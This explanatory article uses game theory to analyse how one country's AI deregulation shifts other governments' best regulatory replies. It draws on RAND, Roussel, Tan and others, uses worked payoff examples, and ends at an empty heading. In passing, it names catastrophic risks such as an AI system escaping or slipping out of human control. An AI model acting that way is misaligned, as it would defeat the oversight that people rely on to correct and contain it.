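# How one country's AI deregulation changes the best strategy of the others

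## Why does one country's AI policy depend on another's?

AI regulation is the set of rules that governments impose on companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence, such as requirements for testing, disclosure and security. Many governments regulate the same AI products, which are sold across borders, so a change of rules in one country alters the advantages and drawbacks of the rules in others. When one government loosens its rules, the others have to decide whether to loosen, keep or tighten theirs, and each decision gives the other governments a reason to reconsider. Researchers study these chains of reactions with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

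*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces a run of government action on AI safety back to October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's annotated *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required agencies to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that might hinder American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or rescind it. Where an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt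 to paralyze this industry".

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*, promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed voluntarily to let governments evaluate their most advanced models before release. The planned bill would have made this a legal duty, but Jackson (2025) reported in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that it had not arrived by March 2025. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with Washington. Ministers had to decide whether the bill still made sense after American policy had changed.

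### The decision as a game

A game in this sense has *players*, here the American and British governments. Each player chooses a *strategy*: the United States can keep its requirements or revoke them, and Britain can pass its bill or drop it. Every combination of strategies gives each player a *payoff*, a number for how good that player considers the result. Roussel and colleagues take a state's interests to be mainly survival, prosperity and its position among other states. Britain's payoff would depend on economic growth, the safety of its residents and, if Onwurah was right, its standing with the Trump administration.

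The table uses invented numbers, with higher ones better.

| | Britain passes its bill | Britain drops its bill |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps its requirements** | US 6, Britain 6 | US 7, Britain 5 |
| **United States revokes them** | US 7, Britain 2 | US 8, Britain 3 |

A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. While the United States keeps its requirements, Britain gets 6 from passing the bill and 5 from dropping it, so its best response is to pass. Once the United States revokes them, passing brings Britain only 2, because some investment leaves for a country with lighter rules and less careful development in America exposes British residents to more risk whatever Parliament does. Dropping the bill brings 3, so it is now Britain's best response, even though nothing has changed inside Britain.

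An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. With these numbers, the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell. The United States would fall from 8 to 7 by restoring its requirements, and Britain would fall from 3 to 2 by reviving its bill. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for every player. Britain began with 6 and now has 3, and it cannot improve that result on its own.

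Now suppose that dropping the bill would give Britain a payoff of 1 instead of 3, because ministers put more weight on accidents at home. This one change makes passing the bill Britain's best choice even after the American revocation, and the equilibrium moves to the bottom left. Much of the disagreement over whether countries should match a rival's deregulation is about payoffs like this one, which nobody can observe directly.

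Treating a government as one player is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that the party in power in Washington is playing a second game against the other party, on a four-year electoral cycle, and that a move that helps it at home may hurt it internationally.

### What counts as deregulation

*Strictness* is how much safety effort a country's rules require of AI developers, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most that anyone is considering). *Deregulation* is a fall in strictness. A government can deregulate by repealing a rule, delaying it, exempting companies from it or ceasing to enforce it. Trump's order of 23 January called for several of these.

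A country can change its AI rules without changing how its companies behave. The AGORA database of AI laws classes the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as applying mainly to the government and much less to private companies. A company that tested its models carefully before the order was free to continue afterwards, and it might do so because its customers or another country's law required it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of mathematical models of AI and society, lists users' expectations alongside regulatory scrutiny among the things that can shape how developers design their systems. Strict rules may also change very little if nobody enforces them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, in which a company can respond to a new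 rule by complying, evading it or leaving the market, and the regulator decides whether to pursue evaders or tolerate them.

Formal models often don't distinguish between a government's safety policy and the care developers actually take. Roussel and colleagues represent both with a single number. It is 1 if a state halts development and 0.85 if it continues with standard precautions, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe. This simplification is harmless only where companies do exactly what the rules require.

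Subsidies are also different from deregulation. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that China announced an AI investment fund on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump revoked Biden's order, and that observers took it for a response to tighter American controls on chip exports. Such a fund may speed up Chinese developers as much as a repeal would, but it leaves Chinese rules as strict as before. A rival that sees only the faster progress could easily mistake a subsidy for deregulation and respond by repealing its own rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, lists industrial policy and the prevention of harm as separate aims, which every major jurisdiction prioritises differently. It also judges that the Trump administration has moved towards more state influence over the AI industry in the name of winning the race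 with China, which shows that a government can drop safety requirements while increasing its influence over the industry.

### How one country's loosening reaches another

The first channel is speed. Safety tests and staged releases take time, and a developer that no longer has to do them may get to the next capability sooner. Roussel and colleagues put this into a formula for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. If a state would win with probability *P* when both sides take equal care, then by racing against a rival that has paused it wins with probability

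*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*B*)), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

Here *s* is the racer's safety level and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. Two equally matched states start with a 50% chance each. With *s* at 0.85, the racer's chance rises to about 82% if *σ* is 0.1 and about 68% if *σ* is 0.2. These effects are large, but they assume a rival that has stopped racing altogether. If the racer gives up only a hundredth of the scale, so that *s* is 0.99, its chance rises to only about 52.5% with *σ* at 0.1. Scrapping a duty to report test results is surely closer to an *s* of 0.99 than to one of 0.85.

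Even a small expected slowdown in AI development can discourage governments from regulating it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article on the idea of an AI arms race, argues that the G7 countries agreed on risk reports but kept them voluntary because no member wanted to hold back its own industry.

The second channel is exposure to *shared risk*, the part of the harm from unsafe AI that falls on all countries whichever of them caused it. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are the clearest example, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking abilities of such models. British rules on British developers do not reduce the risk from a model released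 elsewhere. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues, however, that many of the most severe dangers of advanced AI, unlike those of a nuclear arsenal, may fall first on its own developers and their immediate users. To the extent that this is right, a country that loosens its rules takes on much of the added danger itself, and has more reason to hesitate than it would if the risk were shared evenly.

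Third, companies and investment may move. Lancieri and colleagues read Trump's order of 23 January as inviting companies to shift operations to the United States. They use the term *regulatory arbitrage* for a company's choice of where to work or sell in order to face looser rules. They argue that the American order raises the stakes for a country of keeping stricter rules.

Speed and movement both give other governments reason to loosen their rules too. Exposure could push them either way, because a government that sees the world getting more dangerous may want more protection at home, or may conclude that its own rules now protect too little to justify their burden. The relative strength of these effects determines a country's reaction slope, which is how far, and in which direction, its best level of strictness moves when the average strictness of the others changes.

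### The powers at the end of 2026

An *AI power* is a country or bloc whose AI industry or market is large enough that its rules affect other governments' choices. The world of AI is *multipolar*, meaning it has more than two AI powers.

The United States and China each have several organisations working near the limit of what AI can do, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The European Union matters chiefly for its market, because companies that want to sell in its 27 member states must take account of its AI Act. CERRE counts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore among the "middle powers", which it acknowledges are a mixed group. These countries all prefer international agreement and non-binding standards, and foreign companies hold most of the private power over the AI they use. South Korea has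 a similar interest in common standards, and joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. India brings a very large number of users, and the Gulf states bring capital and energy for data centres.

The two leaders, the United States and China, were about three months apart on 3 December 2026, judging by their public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available proprietary model to score as high on a common index. That was Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. Laboratories in either country may have stronger models that they have not released.

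A three-month gap is short by past standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. These estimates use different tests and models, so the drop from eight months to three is partly due to how the gap was measured. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the gap may widen to as much as nine months as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's.

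### Why two players are not enough

Most formal models of AI races have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that very few states have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. The assumption is fair for a race to superintelligence, but it can give the wrong answer about AI rules in general, because when one country changes its rules, the others respond to each other's responses as well as to the original change.

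Suppose Britain would keep its AI bill if only the United States loosened its rules, but would drop it if Japan did too, because investors could then choose between two countries with lighter rules. Suppose also that Japan follows the United States. If the United States loosens its rules, Japan does the same, and Britain then drops its bill. This sequence of adjustments is called a *cascade*, and looking at any two of the countries alone would not reveal it. An analyst who considered only the United States and Britain, for example, would predict that Britain keeps its bill.

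A third country or bloc can also keep others from deregulating. A British government that would match American deregulation if only the two countries were involved may keep its rules if the European Union does, because British companies sell there and must meet European rules anyway. CERRE advises the EU to build a "countermodel" together with the middle powers, an option that would not exist if the United States and China were the only players. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of scientific collaboration, mentions a widespread guess that American restrictions will push China towards closer partnerships with the EU and others. Roussel and colleagues, however, expect from earlier work on AI races that each additional contender for superintelligence would shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is a state's best strategy. The two views are compatible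 because a country that joins the race adds pressure on everyone in it, while a country with a large market and no prospect of winning can give others a reason to keep their rules.

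## Is matching a rival's deregulation always the best reply?

Simple arithmetic can answer this question when there are only two countries and two strategies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analysed such a game for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country chooses either a cautious *baseline* strategy or an *accelerated* one, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risks. A government that scraps safety requirements is accelerating in this sense if its developers respond by going faster.

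### RAND's model

The two countries choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of using the first country's AGI. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of an AI system, its use to create weapons of mass destruction, or conflict between great powers.

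Suppose the rival is cautious. Caution then brings a country 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* on average, while acceleration brings (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Acceleration is better if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain from a better chance of coming first. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows one country's average payoff for two values of *c*.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
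|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 1:** caution | 7 | 4.8 |
| ***c* = 1:** acceleration | 7.2 | 6 |
| ***c* = 2:** caution | 7 | 3.8 |
| ***c* = 2:** acceleration | 6.2 | 5 |

When *c* is 1, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. Here each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 6. If both had been cautious, each would have got 7.

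When *c* is 2, accelerating against a cautious rival brings only 6.2, so a country does better to stay cautious if its rival is cautious. It should still accelerate if its rival does. This is a *coordination game* with two equilibria, one in which both countries are cautious and one in which both accelerate. Game theorists call this version a *stag hunt*, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

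If a country in a stag hunt has to choose before it knows its rival's choice, caution is better when it expects its rival to be cautious with a probability *q* greater than 1.2/*c*. This threshold is 60% when *c* is 2 and 12% when *c* is 10, so a greater shared danger makes it easier for two countries to be cautious together.

The right-hand column of the table shows that once a country's rival has accelerated, acceleration beats caution by 1.2 in both games. This margin stays the same however large *c* is, because one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost on both. A government that keeps its rules after its rival has dropped them gives up part of its chance of coming first and gets no safety in return. Matching a rival's deregulation is therefore always the best reply in this model, and Abraham and colleagues draw the same conclusion for every version of the game they analyse.

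### When matching adds to the danger

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1 if one accelerates and by 3 if both do. Against a cautious rival, acceleration still brings 7.2 and caution 7. Against an accelerating rival, caution still brings 4.8 but acceleration now brings only 7 − 3 = 4, so the best reply to deregulation is to hold back.

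This game is called *chicken*. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates it with the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With the numbers above, there are two stable results, each with one country accelerating and the other holding back. The cautious country gets 4.8 and its rival 7.2, so each would like the other to hold back. A government may even hurry to deregulate first, hoping that the other will then have to be careful for both of them.

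Abraham and colleagues regard the game of chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI. With their single fixed cost, it could arise only under strange conditions, such as acceleration that benefits the world as a whole. If the cost can grow with the number of accelerating countries, chicken can arise without such conditions. In general, a country should match its rival if the gain from a better chance of coming first is greater than the harm its own acceleration adds. With a gain of 1.2, there are four possible games.

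| | Joining in adds less than 1.2 | Joining in adds more than 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceleration by one country costs less than 1.2** | Prisoner's dilemma: always accelerate | Chicken: do the opposite of the rival |
| **Acceleration by one country costs more than 1.2** | Stag hunt: do the same as the rival | Harmony: always be cautious |

Which of these is realistic depends on the kind of danger. If the main fear is a single system that escapes control, one careless developer may already create most of the risk and a second may add little, which favours matching. Harm from accidents and misuse is more likely to add up, because each country's products cause separate damage. The harm could also more than double if two governments cut corners during the same military crisis and each misread the other's systems. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,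 2026), a later RAND paper, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

The argument for matching is also stronger the more the deregulation speeds up developers. If dropping a reporting duty improves a country's odds against a cautious rival only from 50% to 55%, then *x* is 0.45 and the gain from matching falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Matching is then a mistake if it adds more than 0.3 to the expected harm.

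### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result than RAND. The model concerns the last stage of a race, when a country could deploy AGI at once or leave its rival to do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI if it is safe, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss to each country if it is not, and *I* the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is

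*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the expected loss appears in both payoffs and cancels when a country compares them. It will deploy first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible *D* may be.

If *π* is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100, deploying first is better than following when AGI is worth more than 10, but better than having no AGI at all only when it is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. If AGI is worth 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 12 but deploys anyway, because a follower would expect to lose 20. Doubling *D* to 200 increases these losses to 32 and 40. The difference is still 8, so neither country has more reason to stop, and the suicide region now extends from 10 to 60.

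In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The damage from war therefore counts against striking instead of canceling out. With the same numbers, the prize for a successful first strike would have to exceed 35 instead of 10.

In RAND's model, *c* also cancels out once the rival accelerates. But countries in RAND's game choose before the race has begun, so a large enough *c* can make mutual caution stable. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, which removes that possibility. The two models therefore differ on the effect of a limited AI disaster that frightened both governments. In RAND's game, it could raise *c* from 1 to 2 and so turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs themselves, for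 instance through liability for unsafe deployment or a treaty to share the winnings.

Tan's result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for ordinary AI rules. One is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower received a quarter of the value, AGI would have to be worth 20 instead of 10 before a country would rush to deploy it, and if the shares were equal, countries would have no reason to rush.

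The other assumption is that AGI is equally safe whichever country deploys it. Tan relaxes this to study governments that trust their own precautions more than their rival's. The advantage of leading then becomes

*πV* − *I* + *D*(*π* − *π*ʳ),

where *π* is the safety of the country's own AGI and *π*ʳ that of its rival's. Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*. A country that rates its own AGI at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8 gains an extra 10 from leading when *D* is 100, so fear of catastrophe makes it race harder.

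Under the same formula, restraint can also be the better reply. Suppose a country could overtake its rival only by dropping so many precautions that its AGI would be safe with probability 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the rival's. With *V* at 20, it would gain 14 from safe AGI, spend 8 and add 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe, so leading would be worse than following by 4. The loss from a shared catastrophe drops out of the comparison only if the country's own deregulation doesn't change the probability of that catastrophe.

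### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model states that either race to superintelligence or pause, and they reach the most hopeful conclusion of the three papers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence at *C*, so a *C* of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. Losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused, regardless of what the loser did.

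Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, so *W* is 1, and the measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*, is 0.1. If both race, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe victory, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses alone, it still wins about 18% of the time, always without a catastrophe. Its chance of a safe victory falls by about 24 percentage points, and the risk of catastrophe falls by about 2.7 points. Pausing is the better choice if *C* is greater than about 8.9.

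A mutual pause is stable at a much lower *C*, anything above about 1.6, because neither state then gains by racing against a paused rival. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier to justify, and with *σ* at 0.2 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In a fourth case, which occurs only when the states are unequal, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

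The crucial difference between the moratorium paper's model and RAND's is what happens when a careful country beats a careless one. Abraham and colleagues, in RAND's model, subtract the full *c* from both countries' payoffs even then. If they subtracted it only when an accelerating country came first, RAND's numbers would give a pattern similar to the moratorium paper's. With *A*, *B* and *x* as before, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for *c* below about 1.7 and a stag hunt between 1.7 and 4. Above 4, caution would be the best choice whatever the rival did, because a cautious country still wins 30% of the time and prevents the catastrophe when it does.

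The case for pausing alone depends on the odd assumption that a state which has halted development would still win 18% of the time. If its chance were zero, its pause would not reduce the risk, *C* would cancel just as *D* does in Tan's model, and matching would again be the best reply. The assumption is more plausible for a country that keeps strict testing rules while its developers go on working, because it gives up less speed and its careful developers have a real chance of being first.

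### Is the race a stag hunt?

Several authors deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, states this view most clearly. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out is too great. Ash argued that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%".

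In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds superintelligence. If someone builds it, doom follows with probability *p*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *D* is the size of the loss from doom. If the loss from doom equals the gain from winning, the threshold is 50%, as Ash supposed. It falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 1% if it is 99 times the gain. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

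Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view from their opponents' premises. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control, so each side should prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's self-interest, partly because it would make safety research less likely to succeed and partly because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish country.

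Babic and Wong call AI a stag hunt for a different reason. They point out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't prevent another's, and that both gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. This is a good argument for a high *B*, the payoff of the country that comes second. But it doesn't show which game the countries are playing, because a military advantage can still go mainly to the first country even if everyone can share the commercial benefits.

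Even in a stag hunt, where mutual caution is an equilibrium, a government whose rival has just deregulated does best to race too. In the essay's model, this holds for any *p* below 100%, because refusing to build exposes a country to defeat and leaves the risk from the winner's system unchanged. The stag-hunt argument therefore supports making an agreement before either side has moved, or trying to restore one, but not restraint by one side alone.

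The essay's author adds in a comment that this changes if the loser's AI can also cause doom, because a second builder then adds to the danger. Suppose that the two systems are equally dangerous and fail independently, and that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, restraint becomes the best reply to a rival that builds. That threshold is just above the 10% at which the game became a stag hunt. Much of the dispute over matching therefore depends on whether the first superintelligence would prevent or neutralise later ones, as the essay's main model assumes.

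### The payoffs that leaders believe in

Governments act on the payoffs they expect, which may not be the true ones. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an undated online essay, accepts that racing may make safe AI harder to build, which would make the game more like a stag hunt. But it argues that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win.

American leaders have often spoken as if the payoffs favoured racing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.". In RAND's terms, he treats *B* as very low. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system's goals differ from its users'. This implies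 that *c* is smaller than the gain from coming first. Leaders may make such statements partly to win support for policies they want for other reasons, so the statements are imperfect evidence of what they expect.

Arbel and Tokson think that the belief in a race is mistaken but could become true if governments act on it. When one government invests or deregulates because it believes in a race, the other sees a threat and responds in kind, which then looks like proof that the race was real. The stag hunt with a *c* of 2 shows how this could happen. In that game, caution is worthwhile only if a country is at least 60% confident that its rival will be cautious, and talk of winning a race can push that confidence below 60% even if neither side's true payoffs have changed.

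Beliefs could also move towards caution. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing public statements by researchers, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. But they see only limited room for a moratorium at present. Trump has also since revoked the Biden order that was one of their main examples of government concern.

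One pessimistic government can be enough to end mutual caution. Suppose Washington thinks coming second would be a disaster, so its *B* is −10 instead of 4. Its gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and it will accelerate even if *c* is 2. China, whose *B* is still 4, would have preferred mutual caution, but its best reply is now to accelerate too, for a payoff of 5 instead of 3.8. If the cost is instead 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, Washington still accelerates, because its gain of 4 exceeds any harm it adds. China would gain only 1.2 by following and would add 2 in harm, so it does better to keep its rules.

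## How much should a country loosen or tighten in reply?

The games so far give each country only two choices, but governments can usually choose something in between. Britain, for example, could pass its AI bill with fewer duties, or pass it in full and delay enforcement for a year. A government with such options has to decide both whether to loosen or tighten its rules and by how much.

### Complements and substitutes

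Whether a country should loosen or tighten in reply depends on whether the countries' policies are *strategic substitutes* or *strategic complements*, a distinction economists first drew for competing companies. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) classifies companies' moves by how a more aggressive move by one changes the *marginal* profit of another, meaning what the other would gain from being slightly more aggressive itself. When one oil producer pumps more, the price falls, so an extra barrel is worth less to its competitors and they pump less. Output is a strategic substitute in this case. Airline fares are strategic complements, because when one airline cuts its fares, its competitors usually gain more than before from cutting their own.

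If a rival's deregulation lowers the value of making AI rules a little stricter at home, strictness is a strategic complement and the best reply is to loosen. If the deregulation raises that value, strictness is a strategic substitute and the best reply is to tighten.

A rival's deregulation could expose a country to great damage from unsafe foreign models without changing the country's best response, if its own rules would still prevent exactly as much harm as before. This is why the loss from catastrophe dropped out of Tan's comparison between leading and following.

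RAND's payoffs contain the same distinction. When a rival accelerates, a country's gain from accelerating rises by 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 points in the stag hunt, so caution is a strategic complement in both games. In the game of chicken, the gain falls by 1 point, so caution is a strategic substitute.

### A model with degrees of strictness

A simple model shows how large the reply should be. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A country chooses its strictness *s*, between 0 and 1, to get the highest value of

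*vs* − ½*s*² − *bs*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the average strictness of the other countries. The first term is the benefit of safety rules at home, such as fewer accidents and more public trust. The second is their cost, which rises faster and faster because a government can start with the cheapest precautions. The third depends on how lax the others are. It disappears if they are all at full strictness, and it grows as they loosen.

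A little more strictness adds *v* − *s* − *b*(1 − *m*) to the payoff for each unit. The country should tighten while this is positive and loosen while it is negative, so its best response is

*s* = *v* − *b*(1 − *m*).

The reaction slope is *b*. If the other countries' average strictness falls by 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the country's best strictness falls by 0.05. If *b* is negative, the country's best strictness rises when the others' average falls.

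The slope *b* equals the competitive disadvantage of being stricter than others, through lost investment or slower development, minus any rise in the value of a country's own safety when others are lax. For example, a disadvantage of 0.5 with no change in the value of safety gives a slope of 0.5, and a disadvantage of 0.25 with a rise of 0.5 gives a slope of −0.25.

Suppose a country has one rival and both have a strictness of 0.6. The rival then drops to 0.2 and stays there. The table shows the best response for two different countries.

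| | *v* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.5, *b* = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival at 0.6** | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| **Rival at 0.2** | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7 |

The country with a slope of 0.5 loosens by half as much as its rival did, while the country with a slope of −0.25 tightens by a quarter as much. The two countries' rules were equally strict before the rival moved, so nobody could have predicted their opposite reactions from the rules alone. Estimating the slope requires evidence about payoffs or past reactions, and economists have studied such reactions most closely in tax policy.

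In this model, a country's loss is half the square of the difference between the strictness it chooses and the best strictness. The next table shows this loss for four replies to the rival's drop in strictness.

| Reply | Loss if *v* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 | Loss if *v* = 0.5, *b* = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival at 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Loosen to 0.4 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Stay at 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
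| Tighten to 0.7 | 0.045 | 0 |

Even for the country with a slope of 0.5, matching the rival completely is no better than doing nothing. Either choice leaves the country 0.02 short of the 0.08 it would get from its best reply, a loss of a quarter. The argument that a government must match its rival because competition matters therefore holds only if the slope is close to 1, not merely positive.

A government may also not know which column applies to it. If it thinks the two equally likely, its best choice is 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7. Staying at 0.6 is almost as good, with an expected loss of 0.0125 against 0.01125. So a government that is unsure of the slope's sign has a reason to move little at first. This advice would be worse if a small difference in rules could suddenly drive away a large share of a country's AI industry, because the loss from a mistake would then jump instead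 of growing gradually.

Oddly, the payoff of the country with the negative slope rises from 0.18 to 0.245 when the rival deregulates, because the formula leaves out harm that the country can't prevent. Subtracting 0.5 × (1 − *m*) for that harm would turn the rise into a fall of 0.135, and the best response would still be 0.7. Tightening in reply limits the damage, but the country may still end up much worse off than before.

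### Why shared risk can push either way

Whether danger from abroad makes care at home more or less worthwhile depends on how the efforts of different countries combine.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways individual contributions can determine something that everyone shares. Under *summation*, which later authors also call *total effort*, the result depends on the sum of the contributions. Under the *weakest-link* rule it depends on the smallest, and under the *best-shot* rule on the largest. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders, or on its height at the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

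Varian works out the best responses for two people who keep a computer system running. Each benefits if the system works but bears the burden of their own effort. More effort makes failure less likely, with diminishing returns. In the total-effort case, each person has a target for the combined effort and supplies whatever the other doesn't. If countries chose strictness the same way, a country with a target of 1.2 for combined strictness would choose 0.6 when its rival was at 0.6, and 1.0 if the rival dropped to 0.2. It would tighten by as much as its rival loosened, which is a reaction slope of −1.

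In the weakest-link case, effort above the other country's level is wasted, so each country matches the other up to the level it would want for itself. A country that wanted a strictness of 0.8 would follow its rival from 0.6 down to 0.2, a reaction slope of 1. But it wouldn't react if its rival went from 1.0 to 0.9, because 0.9 is still stricter than it wants to be. The slope can therefore differ between a small deregulation and a large one, which the straight line in the illustrative model doesn't capture.

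Slopes of −1 and 1 are extremes. Varian's model contains no competition between the two people, and in the weakest-link case it treats any effort above the minimum as worthless. A milder version of the weakest-link case is more realistic for AI. Suppose that a disaster in either country's systems would ruin both countries, and that the systems fail independently. If each country has a 10% chance of causing disaster, the chance that both are safe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one country halved its risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 85.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If its rival's risk were 50%, the same reduction would raise the chance of safety from 45% to 47.5%, so the country's own care would be worth a little over half as much.

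When the risks are small, a rival's deregulation barely reduces the value of a country's own precautions. If deregulation raised the rival's risk of causing a disaster from 1% to 5%, precautions at home would lose only about 4% of their value. The argument that a country should drop its precautions because its rival has already endangered everyone therefore works only if the rival is quite likely to cause a disaster. Competition may still be a separate, good reason to loosen.

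When safety depends on the total care all countries take, a rival's deregulation raises the value of a country's own care only if care has diminishing returns. Suppose harm starts at 100 and each unit of care, from any country, prevents half of what remains. A country's first unit then prevents 12.5 if other countries supply two units, but 25 if they supply only one. If every unit instead prevented the same amount of harm, a rival's deregulation would not change the value of a country's own care.

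### What each kind of risk does to the others' effort

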